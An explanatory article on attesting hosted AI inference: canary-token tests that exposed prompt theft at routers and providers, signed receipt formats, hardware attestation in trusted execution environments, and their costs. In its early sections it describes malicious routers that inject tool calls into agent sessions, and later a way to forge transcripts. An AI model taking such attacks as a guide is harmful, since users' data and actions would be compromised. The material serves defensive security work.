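# Cryptographic attestation of AI inference requests and responses

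## What a user cannot check when sending a request to an AI model

Cryptographic attestation of AI inference is a set of techniques that produce checkable evidence about what happened to a request sent to a hosted AI model. Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. Most people and companies that use large models send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the response. These attestation techniques come from older parts of computer security, chiefly digital signatures, processors with protected memory, and public logs that nobody can change without being detected.

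Attestation is needed because users see so little of how their requests are handled. A response is text with a few labels, such as a model name and a time. The provider writes those labels, and could send the same ones even if it ran a cheaper model or kept a copy of the exchange after promising not to. Contracts, reputation and the law give providers good reasons to behave honestly, but they don't let a user check a particular response.

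### The path of one request

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to find a bug, the app on the programmer's laptop sends a request containing the question, the name of the model, and usually much more, because a coding agent includes whatever it is working with. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher put a decoy model server on the open internet. Scanners found it, relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of free services. The server then received a real coding session, including the conversation history, from a user who presumably thought they were using a well-known model.

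The app may contact a provider directly, but it often goes through a router, which passes the request to one of several providers. OpenRouter, the router at the centre of the events described below, covered more than 500 models and 80 providers as of August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter*.

The connection from app to router uses the same encryption as a banking website, so the Wi-Fi operator and the internet carriers see only addresses, timing and the amount of data. But the router has to decrypt the request to find out which model the user wants. It then picks a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. Between the two connections, the router holds the whole request as plain text and can read, rewrite or save it.

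The provider decrypts the request again. As Western University's *Conversational AI is a Privacy Trap that's Easy to Ignore* explains, the provider's systems then add the conversation history, personal settings and standing instructions to the user's text, break the result into numbered fragments and run them through the model. A parallel system scans the input for policy violations. Depending on the platform, the provider may also cache the text, log it or flag it for a human reviewer. It may also forward the request to another company, and nothing in the response would reveal this. The response returns through the same parties, and each can read, change and copy it too.

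Changing traffic can do more immediate harm than copying it when an agent acts on what it receives. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises an audit of 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine of them, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious tool calls into sessions. A tool call is an instruction in a model's output that the app carries out, such as running a command. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud keys that the researchers had left in the traffic, and one altered a transaction to steal cryptocurrency from a decoy wallet.

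A company that runs its own router still has this problem. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used router program. According to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, it stole credentials and, where the router kept a database, also copied out the stored keys for every provider.

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep requests and responses after processing them, and a router can let users restrict their requests to providers that make this promise. OpenRouter offers this setting, but it applies only to the choice of provider, not to plugins and tools such as web search. The router does not guarantee what the provider then does. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, classifies one clause of OpenRouter's privacy policy as disclaiming responsibility for how model providers handle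 users' inputs.

### The Dragos experiment

Most of the routers in the audit were free ones that a cautious company would avoid. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, tested widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, led the work and reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November 2026, sending two million prompts that contained canary tokens. A canary token is a link or password with no legitimate use, planted as bait so that any use of it sets off an alarm.

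KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos gave each prompt its own web links and credentials between July and November 2026. Some credentials were working keys to empty, fully logged accounts on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). Because each secret existed in only one place, Dragos could trace any use of it to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

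To find out where the prompts went, Dragos put the address of an image on its own server in each request. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also made some requests slightly faulty, because each router tends to wrap the error message from the hop behind it, and the layers show the chain of routers. The company traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

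The worst finding was that attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, one per request, during a few short windows in late October. The thieves tested some keys within hours, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the keys were then used for tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The prompts containing these keys had travelled alongside real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

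At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag. A provider can delete everything on schedule, as promised, and still have an intruder copying requests as they arrive. In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker had access to the point where requests enter the provider's systems. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests.

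Other exposures needed no break-in. On one inference marketplace, where resellers compete on price, sellers offered the lowest price, switched on ordinary request logging and kept the requests they received. Someone on a home broadband connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test machines. Dragos also found a router quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

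The evidence about one Chinese AI lab is harder to interpret. Its systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including those in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Moore later identified the lab to Reuters as MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The links were opened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. MiniMax replied that a security system had extracted links from the messages, stored them and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said that it had not kept full conversations, had stopped the practice, and had found no sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined.

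Automatic link-checking would explain most of the visits, but not so easily the ones that came 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt. Somebody posted the link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it got the rest elsewhere. KBY Technologies infers that a copy of the full prompt was stored, but a security log of links, which MiniMax admits to having kept, would have been enough. Either way, part of the request remained stored more than three weeks after it was processed, and people saw it.

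### Which providers OpenRouter removed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) followed on 22 November. The company had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified all potentially affected customers. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It was adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously and examining network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties.

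Press reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO, a Spanish-language technology site that cites BleepingComputer, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter's own statement does not name the removed providers. Under a separate heading, it links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and adds that not all affected providers have posted publicly. The most likely explanation is that someone read the list of notices as the list of removals. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* keeps the two lists separate, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) found that the removed companies were still unnamed as of 1 December. No one has established that the providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found breached.

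According to ENTER.CO's summary, Together AI said an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Novita misconfigured its routing and, from 28 May to 11 November, passed some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. Phala reported an intruder on a server that handled OpenRouter traffic in late October. Customers of any of the three companies could have received good answers throughout.

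### What a planted secret can show

If somebody uses a planted key, the prompt that carried it has leaked, because there is hardly any other way to get a long random key that existed in only one request. An opened link is weaker evidence because software opens links too, which is the central issue in the MiniMax dispute. Neither a used key nor an opened link identifies who read the prompt by itself. Dragos could often narrow down where a leak happened only because it had sent each secret once, along a known route.

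Silence is much harder to interpret. Suppose an intruder copies a fraction *p* of the requests at some provider and tries out a fraction *q* of the secrets found in them. If a tester plants *n* secrets, the chance that none of them ever sets off an alarm is

(1 − *pq*)ⁿ

A test with 300 planted keys has about a 5% chance of missing an intruder who copies 1% of requests and tries every key in them. If the intruder tries only one key in a hundred, that chance rises to 97%. If the intruder wants source code or business plans and never tries a key, no number of planted keys will reveal the theft. These figures also assume that the intruder copies requests at random, so they may overstate how well the test works. If an attacker copies only during certain hours, a tester who sends no planted keys during those hours will miss the attack.

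A planted secret can prove that a person or program extracted it from a prompt, but it can never prove that nobody did. OpenRouter's plan to run such tests continuously is useful because it should catch careless thieves and some careless providers. However, a hospital or law firm cannot conclude from a clean result that its own requests stayed private. It would need positive evidence of how the provider's machines handled those requests.

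### Hashes, signatures and public keys

Most such evidence starts from two tools. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. It is designed so that nobody can find two texts with the same hash. Anyone who has recorded a text's hash can therefore check later whether the text has changed. The hash does not reveal the text, but anyone can test guesses against it, so a text as short as "yes" is easy to discover.

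Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not show where a text came from. A digital signature does, using a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, because it is the only key that can make a valid signature, and publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signature.

RSA, one of the older signature methods, is simple enough to work through with tiny numbers. Let a provider publish the pair (33, 3) as its public key and keep the number 7 secret. The provider wants to sign the response "hello". To keep the arithmetic small, it takes only the first character of the hash, which is 2. It raises 2 to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

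2⁷ = 128 = 3 × 33 + 29

The signature is 29, and the provider sends it along with the response. The user, who knows only 33 and 3, raises the signature to the third power:

29³ = 24,389 = 739 × 33 + 2

The remainder is 2, which matches the hash of "hello", so the signature is valid. If a router had changed the response to "Hello", the user would compute a hash that starts with 1, which would not match, and know that something was wrong.

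These numbers are too small for real use. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and then easily work out the secret 7. RSA signatures today typically use a number of more than 600 digits, which is far too long to factor in practice, and they cover the whole hash instead of its first character.

A valid signature on a text shows that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact text, but not that the text is true. A provider can run model Y and sign "model X wrote this", and the signature will still be valid. The provider would later find it hard to deny making that statement, which is of some use in a dispute. The user also needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the provider, or the router could sign with its own key and pass it off as the provider's.

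### Six separate claims

People who describe AI as "verified" or "private" often conflate several properties that a user, or an auditor acting for the public, might want proved. Each property needs its own kind of evidence, and proving one often leaves the others unproven.

1. The user sent this text and received that one. Signed hashes of both can settle it, and would expose a router that altered either. They have no bearing on who else read them.
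2. This model produced the response. The evidence has to concern the model itself: a reading taken by hardware of what the machine loaded, or statistical tests on the model's answers.
3. This code handled the request. A provider can run the right model behind software that logs every prompt, or forward requests elsewhere by mistake, as Novita did. Proof here means a trustworthy report of exactly which programs were running.
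4. Nobody else read it. The attackers whom Dragos caught left the responses alone, so a signature on each response would have revealed nothing. Protection has to come from encryption that ends only inside hardware that neither staff nor intruders can look into.
5. The record is complete. A provider could hand an auditor a thousand authentic signed records and hold back the ten embarrassing ones. Signatures on the thousand don't help. The auditor needs some way to detect a gap.
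6. Nobody kept the data or reused it. This may be the hardest of the six, because a copy can sit anywhere and its absence leaves nothing to sign. Together AI's stolen samples were prompts from June and July that were still in storage when an outsider found the way in.

Some of the claims depend on one another. Someone who can establish exactly which code handled a request, and can read that code and see that it never writes prompts to disk or sends them elsewhere, has also partly verified the fourth and sixth claims. How far depends on whether any machine not running that code ever held the request in readable form. On the path described above, at least two usually do: the router and the provider's own front end.

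## Signed receipts for requests and responses

A receipt is a signed record that ties one request to one response, usually through their hashes. It lets a user prove which response a provider vouched for, even to someone who trusts neither the user nor the router in between. A receipt requires only the hash functions and signatures described above, but whether it is useful as evidence depends on several small details.

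### How to build a receipt

The user and the provider first have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash. Most AI services exchange JSON, a text format made of named fields, and programs may reorder the fields or add spaces without changing the meaning. The requests `{"model":"x","text":"Hello"}` and `{"text": "Hello", "model": "x"}` mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. Even an invisible character changes the hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but with a line break added at the end, it begins with 5891b5b5. For this reason, Phala's *Confidential AI API*, the documentation of a service that signs its responses, points out that its sample request has no line break at the end.

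A canonical form removes the ambiguity by fixing the order of the fields, the spacing and the spelling of numbers. Alternatively, both sides can hash the exact bytes sent, as Phala does now. This is simpler, but the hashes won't match if a router re-encodes the request, even when its meaning stays the same.

Next, the provider hashes the request and the response separately. It adds its own name, the model's name, the time and a nonce, which is a random value that the user sent with the request. If the request were just the word "Hello" and the response "hello", the receipt might look like this:

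```
{
  "issuer": "api.provider.example",
  "model": "model-x",
  "nonce": "9f2c61d07be4a835",
  "request_hash": "185f8db3…",
  "response_hash": "2cf24dba…",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:15:30Z",
  "signature": "…"
}
```

The signature covers every other field. To check the receipt, the user hashes their own copies of the request and response and compares the results with the hashes in the receipt. The user then confirms that the receipt contains the nonce they sent, because a router could otherwise answer a repeated request with an old response and its genuine receipt. Finally, the user checks the signature with the provider's public key. The user can do all of this offline and without the provider's help, but must get the key from a source other than the receipt.

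If a signed receipt joins the request and response without marking where one ends and the other begins, a user can move text between them without invalidating the signature. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes EigenAI, a service that signs four items joined with no separators: a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. For example, a user could send the prompt "Should I sell my shares? Yes, sell everything." and get the reply that the model can't give financial advice. The user could later claim to have asked only "Should I sell my shares?" and to have received the rest as the answer. If EigenAI signs exactly what its documentation describes, the signature is still valid, because the joined text is the same.

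### AEX: receipts that allow for intermediaries

Requests often change for legitimate reasons on the way to a model. A company's gateway, which handles its outgoing requests, may fill in default settings or add standing instructions, and a filter may remove phone numbers from the answer. If a receipt allowed no changes, verification would fail for many honest responses. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format that distinguishes changes someone has signed for from undisclosed ones.

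AEX is an add-on to the interfaces that AI services already use. The user's program requests a receipt by adding a field to the request. It can mark the receipt as required, so that a service that cannot sign has to return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The program also specifies whether the receipt protects the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. In the last case, the receipt also records which of the named fields were absent, so a gateway cannot secretly add a list of tools that the user never supplied.

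The signer then computes a request commitment, a hash that fixes the request without displaying it:

request commitment = SHA-256(label ‖ canonical form of the chosen fields, the rule for choosing them and the nonce)

The symbol ‖ means concatenation, and the label prevents a hash made for one purpose from being accepted for another. If an intermediary changed the request, the receipt can include a second hash, the effective request commitment, computed the same way over the version the service ran.

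A chain of signed notes connects the two hashes. Suppose a company gateway updates old settings in a request and a router then adds a safety instruction. The gateway signs a note linking hash A to hash B, and the router signs one linking B to C. The final signature covers A, C and the answer. The user recomputes A from their request and checks that the notes link A to C. If another router altered the request between the gateway and the first router without signing a note, the chain would have a gap and the check would fail.

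The provider likewise signs a hash of its original answer, and each intermediary that edits the answer signs a note linking the old version to the new one. However, the user may see only hashes of the earlier versions, and so may be unable to tell from a valid chain whether an intermediary removed a phone number or reversed a medical recommendation. Guan accepts this limit and does not claim that signed changes are reasonable.

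Streaming, in which a service sends its answer a few words at a time, needs extra machinery. AEX gives each piece a hash Hᵢ that covers its position *i* as well as its content, and folds these hashes into a running chain:

chain₀ = SHA-256(label ‖ request commitment ‖ effective request commitment)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The provider signs the last value in the chain. If a legal answer arrives in three pieces, "The clause is", "not" and "enforceable", and a router drops the middle one, the user's chain ends at a different value from the signed one. If a router cuts the connection early, the final signature never arrives. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that the user can rely on whatever arrived before a break. AEX forbids checkpoints once an intermediary has edited the answer, because the pieces the provider signed are no longer the ones the user received.

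Guan built a prototype and timed 20 runs in each of five set-ups. Checking a receipt took a median of about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds in the slowest set-up, a streamed answer that an intermediary had repackaged. Both are negligible next to the seconds a large model often takes to answer. But everything ran on one machine, with a simulator in place of the model, so the test mainly shows that the bookkeeping takes little time. It doesn't show that rival providers and routers could make their versions work together, which is probably harder.

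### Simpler designs

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a much smaller record, with twelve compulsory fields and a short checking procedure. It includes a hash of the request but, instead of a hash of the response, it has an outcome such as ALLOWED or BLOCKED. In the draft's example, a gateway allows a request for the model gpt-4o after applying a rule called "budget_guard". Such a record could help a bank show that its gateway had blocked a forbidden request. It cannot show what a model answered, so it is not a receipt in the sense used here.

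Chueayen's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Publication does not mean the IETF has endorsed the idea. The same is true of the Attested Inference Receipt, a separate draft that adds hardware evidence, and of *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026).

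Flores borrows from email, where the sender's mail system signs outgoing messages. The provider signs the exact bytes of its answer, the model's name, and a hash of the request as received. Flores also considers a router that sells model X but secretly uses the cheaper model Y. The router can drop the signature, which looks suspicious if the provider has announced that it signs everything. It can try to forge one, but it lacks the provider's key. Or it can pass on the genuine signature, which names Y.

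*llm_sign*, an open-source package, targets the same cheating router using the certificates that websites already have, so nobody has to set up a new directory of keys. A provider has a private key for its web address, and a certificate authority vouches for the matching public key. The package signs each request and response with the private key and encloses the certificate, so the user's program can check the signature much as a browser checks a website. However, anyone who holds the website's private key can also sign AI answers, and that may include an outside company that handles the site's traffic.

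The package's documentation advertises built-in support in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, but only for chat responses that are not streamed. The integration it names, "kexinoh/vllm", is apparently one developer's copy of vLLM, and there is no sign that the main project has adopted it.

### The "signature" on Claude's thinking blocks

When Anthropic's model Claude reasons before it answers, Anthropic's interface returns a "thinking block" with a field called "signature", which developers may mistake for a signature on the output. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that this field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends the field back unchanged with the next message. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it and confirm that Claude produced it, so that Claude can continue from that reasoning.

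Outsiders cannot perform that check. The cryptographer Matthew Green experimented with these fields in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and found what appeared to be authenticated encryption and no actual signature. Authenticated encryption uses a secret key both to hide data and to detect changes, so anyone able to check a block could also forge one. The field also contains Claude's reasoning, whereas a receipt would have to cover the answer the user reads.

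On some newer models, a thinking block is also tied to the conversation before it. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface normally returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier messages. This is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. In principle, someone could check an old transcript for changes by seeing whether the interface accepts it. But the check would work only from the original account or a linked one, so a stranger with only the transcript could not run it. It also would not cover the most recent answer and would depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

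### From a valid signature to what the model said

It is tempting to treat a valid receipt as proof that the model named in it gave this answer to this request. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The request and answer match the hashes in the receipt.
2. The public key belongs to the provider.
3. Nobody else has used the private key.
4. The provider signs only text that a model produced in answer to the request.
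5. The model that produced the text is the one named in the receipt.

Anyone with the texts can check the hashes. A certificate can tie the key to the provider, and careful storage makes theft unlikely. However, Chueayen warns that a stolen key also casts doubt on earlier receipts, because the thief can backdate new ones.

The receipt does not support the last two premises. Signing software signs whatever bytes it receives, even an answer that an employee typed by hand. The documentation for *llm_sign* correctly says that a router cannot swap the model without detection, but the provider can still swap it undetected.

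Even so, Flores argues that a signed false claim gives the deceived user lasting evidence. This should deter some cheating, but only if users have another way to discover the lie, because a receipt that names the wrong model can still have a valid signature.

### A forged transcript in a dispute

Suppose a customer sues a travel company and produces a transcript in which the company's chatbot promises a full refund on a £4,000 holiday. The company says the chatbot refused. Without signed receipts, neither side has strong evidence, because the customer could have edited the transcript and the company could have edited its log.

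Now suppose the model's provider signs every exchange and the company passes the receipts on to its customers. A customer who changes "cannot" to "can" can't pass off the altered answer as genuine, because it doesn't match the signed hash and only the provider can sign a new one. A company that rewrites its log can't pass off the new version as the original either, if the customer kept the receipt for the original answer.

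A customer could also leave the chatbot's answer unchanged but hide the request that produced it. If the customer had typed "Write the reply that a very generous travel company would send", the chatbot might have produced a promise with a genuine receipt. The company can expose this by requiring the customer to show the whole request, which also has to match its hash.

A receipt that covers the whole request can still mislead. Many chat interfaces do not remember earlier messages, so the user's program resends the entire conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. A forger with direct access to the interface can insert a refund promise among those replies, add "Thank you!" as the new message, and receive a valid receipt for the whole exchange. The provider's signature is accurate, but it shows only that the request contained this text. To show that the model wrote the promise,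 the customer would need a separate receipt in which the promise is the response.

A dishonest signer can falsify records more easily because, as Chueayen notes, it chooses the time in the receipt. It could invent an exchange just before the trial and date it to last June. A customer who had kept the original receipt could then show that the signer had signed two conflicting records. Without that receipt, the customer would need an outside party to have recorded when each receipt was created.

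### Guessing what a hash covers

Receipts contain hashes so that people can store and share them without revealing the conversation. This works well for long and unusual texts, but not for predictable ones. Suppose an insurer's program always sends the same request and changes only a nine-digit customer number. There are a billion possible numbers. Someone who knows the standard wording can fill in each number, hash the result and compare it with the receipt. At an assumed speed of ten million hashes a second, which an ordinary computer should manage, trying all of them takes

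10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds

and finding the right one takes 50 seconds on average. Chueayen accordingly tells operators to treat the hash of a request as potentially personal data.

The usual defence is to add a random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. If the salt is 128 bits long and secret, the guesser has to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for every customer number, which is infeasible. AEX mixes the user's nonce into the request hash, but Guan's sample receipt shows the nonce. Anyone holding such a receipt can include the nonce in each guess and finish in the same 100 seconds. A visible nonce still gives identical requests different hashes and stops anyone from preparing a table of guesses in advance.

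Requests and short answers both need a salt. A user who loses the salt can no longer prove what the request contained, because anyone who checks the receipt needs both the salt and the text. Chueayen suggests that signers who want more privacy hash requests with a secret key. Outsiders then cannot guess the request, but they also cannot check it without the signer's help, which defeats much of the receipt's purpose. It seems better to let the user choose the salt and to leave it out of the receipt.

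### Loss of deniability

If a thief publishes someone's private chat about an illness or a crime, the victim can say that the thief made it up, and outsiders may have no way to tell. A receipt stolen with the chat takes that defence away. This happened with email in 2016. Mail systems sign messages to fight forgery and spam, and those signatures let outsiders confirm that many emails stolen from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, were genuine. Flores, whose design copies those signatures, intends the evidence to convince anyone who sees it.

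A receipt need not identify the user or contain the conversation. The blogger meawoppl, who wants AI companies to sign their output, proposes a receipt with only hashes and a few technical details, leaving users to decide whether to reveal the text. This helps if only the receipt leaks, but not if intruders copy the prompts too, as they did in the Dragos experiment, because long conversations often reveal who wrote them.

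Providers could also sign only on request, as AEX does. That would keep anyone from acquiring a permanent record by accident, but an employer or app maker might make the choice for the people who use its software.

If the user and provider share a secret key, the provider can attach a check value that convinces only the user, because the user could have computed it too. A newspaper would then have no reason to believe a stolen copy, but a judge would also have no reason to believe the travel company's customer. Evidence that could convince the judge could also convince the newspaper, so letting users choose which kind they get for each conversation is probably the best compromise.

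### Why large providers do not sign their answers

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined documentation saved on 22 May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, and found that none of the four companies offered a certificate for each output. Anthropic's page on thinking still describes only the encrypted field.

Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses when writing in August 2026, but several smaller providers say they do. Phala issues receipts with hashes of the request it received and the response it returned. EigenAI says it signs every response, and according to 0G's *Verifiable Execution*, every provider on 0G's network does too. 0G's router can also check the signature and report the result, which is convenient but requires the user to trust a router again.

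meawoppl argues that the large companies hold back for money, since adding signatures would take only "an afternoon of engineering work". A signed analysis of a contract could pass from one reader to the next, and the company would be paid for it only once. The technical half of this argument has some support, because Anthropic already attaches cryptographically protected data to thinking blocks, where it guards Anthropic's own interests. An afternoon is surely too optimistic for a service that streams its answers and sells through several cloud platforms.

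The resale theory is less convincing. People can already share unsigned answers, and many answers concern one person's code or documents and have little value to anyone else.

Legal and commercial caution may explain more, though this too is a guess about motives. A signed model name would turn every undisclosed substitution into evidence against the provider. Flores also wants providers to name the exact model version instead of a general label that they can later point at a new version, which would make quiet updates harder. Providers would take on these burdens immediately, even though customers already buy unsigned answers and most of the benefit would go to users in disputes that may never arise.

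## Hardware attestation and how a receipt is tied to it

A receipt shows which text a provider signed, but not what produced it. To learn that, a user has to find out which program held the signing key. Hardware attestation can identify the program because the processor reports which software it loaded and signs the report with a key that the machine's owner cannot access. If that software is public and no other software can use the receipt key, the user can judge a receipt by reading the code and relies much less on the provider's honesty.

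### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read whatever is in memory, including prompts, answers and keys. Cloud companies also run a hypervisor, a program that divides one machine among several customers, and whoever controls it can read every customer's memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that it never gives to the operating system or the hypervisor, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. The processor also detects attempts to change the contents. Attackers with physical access to the machine can sometimes defeat these protections.

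Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are smaller isolated machines that a customer splits off from a rented server. A TEE does not guarantee that a service stays available. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the operator can still stop a protected program or refuse to start it.

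The user needs to know what program is running in the TEE, because a provider could load a genuine TEE with a program that saves every prompt. Encryption alone would not help the user much in that case.

### Remote attestation step by step

*Remote Attestation*, from the AI company Cohere, documents a service that a hospital could use to summarise patient notes with a hosted model. The hospital would run a small program, called a proxy, on its own machines, and the proxy would check the TEE before sending any notes.

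The evidence starts to build up when the TEE starts. Each component hashes the next one before handing over to it, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model. The hardware stores these hashes, called measurements, in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Adding to a register means mixing a new hash into the old value:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

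The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. If someone adds a line to the serving program that saves prompts to disk, the program's hash changes and so does the register's value. Loading the original version afterwards does not restore the old value.

The hospital's proxy sends a new nonce. The hardware puts the nonce, the measurements and some security settings into a report and signs it. NVIDIA, for example, fuses a private signing key that no software can read into each of its GPUs during manufacture. Because the report contains the new nonce, the cloud company cannot replay a report made last month, before it changed the software.

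The proxy also has to rule out a program that imitates a chip. The chip's public key comes with a certificate, which a chain of certificates links to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. A forger can generate a key but can't get the manufacturer to sign it.

The proxy now knows that a genuine chip measured some software, but the measurements are only long strings of characters. It has to compare them with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. Cohere publishes these as signed releases. It also says that its code is open source and its builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. An outsider can therefore read the source, compile it and confirm that it produces the published values. Without this check, a match would show only that the machine runs whatever the provider meant it to run.

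The proxy encrypts the patient notes and sends them only after all these checks. It encrypts them with a public key from the signed report, and the matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The same procedure can protect the provider. In the design that NVIDIA describes, a company delivers its encrypted model to someone else's data centre, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only to a TEE that has passed attestation.

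### Who does the checking

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives standard names to the parties in this exchange. The IETF published it as a shared vocabulary, not a binding standard. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and produces a result, which the relying party uses to decide what to do. The hospital is a relying party because it has to decide whether to send the notes. A chip maker that vouches for its hardware is an endorser, and whoever publishes the expected measurements is a reference value provider.

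One company can play several of these roles, but who acts as verifier matters in practice. When Cohere's service runs on AMD processors, the proxy on the hospital's premises appraises the processor's evidence itself. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because the proxy acts like an employer who investigates an applicant. When the service runs on Intel processors, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. This is the passport model, because the machine presents a document that an authority has already issued.

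The passport model is simpler for the hospital, which only has to check one signature. It adds an outside service that could make mistakes, though the hospital already depends on Intel for the chip. In the background-check model, the hospital keeps control of the decision but still sends the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service. In both cases Cohere supplies the proxy that checks its own service, so a careful customer would want to inspect the proxy or write a replacement.

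### Why the GPU needs its own attestation

Most of a large model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), while the main processor (CPU) receives requests and passes them on. A CPU report therefore covers only some of the hardware that handles a prompt. A provider could run approved software in a genuine CPU TEE and connect it to a GPU in ordinary mode, where the prompt would be unprotected. A GPU report alone can't show whether the program that received the prompt also sent a copy elsewhere.

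In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, a machine whose CPU and GPU each produce their own evidence is a composite device. A lead attester collects all the evidence for the verifier. The program in the CPU's TEE is the natural lead attester. It should fetch the GPU's report itself; otherwise, an operator could pair a genuine CPU report from one machine with a genuine GPU report from another.

Recent NVIDIA systems encrypt data as it travels between the CPU and GPU, and between GPUs when a model is spread over several. Cohere's proxy checks both the CPU and the GPU and confirms that debugging is off, since debugging tools let people look inside a running program.

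### What the protection costs

Published estimates of the slowdown from encrypting all this traffic range from about 1% to almost 40%, mostly because the software and workloads differ.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with an Intel CPU using TDX and eight B200 GPUs. With a well-tuned set-up, protection slowed MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The calculations on the GPU hardly slowed down. The delay came from communication, and when several GPUs were in use, it came mostly from the encrypted traffic among them. Sending instructions from the CPU to each GPU adds a separate delay, which matters most on a single GPU.

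Sending each instruction took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a model and sends about 181 instructions per step of text generation. Protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled all the instructions into one package, each step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without. The extra time needed to send each instruction is why ordinary serving software can be so slow in a TEE. On a single GPU, the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for running models, lost 35–39% of its speed.

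Asad and Grunseid describe these large losses as avoidable, which seems slightly optimistic because they also found large losses when prompts were long and answers short. A hospital that wants thousands of long records sorted into categories cannot change that by adjusting settings. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the losses to the connection between CPU and GPU, and reports that they are relatively larger on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, than on earlier chips. This makes sense if a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting for instructions.

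Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found higher costs on an older GPU, rented from Google's cloud. Their percentages need conversion, because they divide the lost speed by the slower, protected speed. For the model Mistral-7B they report 17.7%, but measured against the unprotected speed the loss is

(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,458.65 = 15.0%

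They also report that users waited 22–28% longer for the first word. However, they sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second on a machine that could finish only about 1.5 a second, so the average wait was 280 seconds without protection and 341 with it. Requests presumably spent most of that time in a queue, so the result is weak evidence of the delay on a service with enough machines. They had also switched off Secure Boot, a standard safeguard against tampering at start-up, so they did not test a fully secured system.

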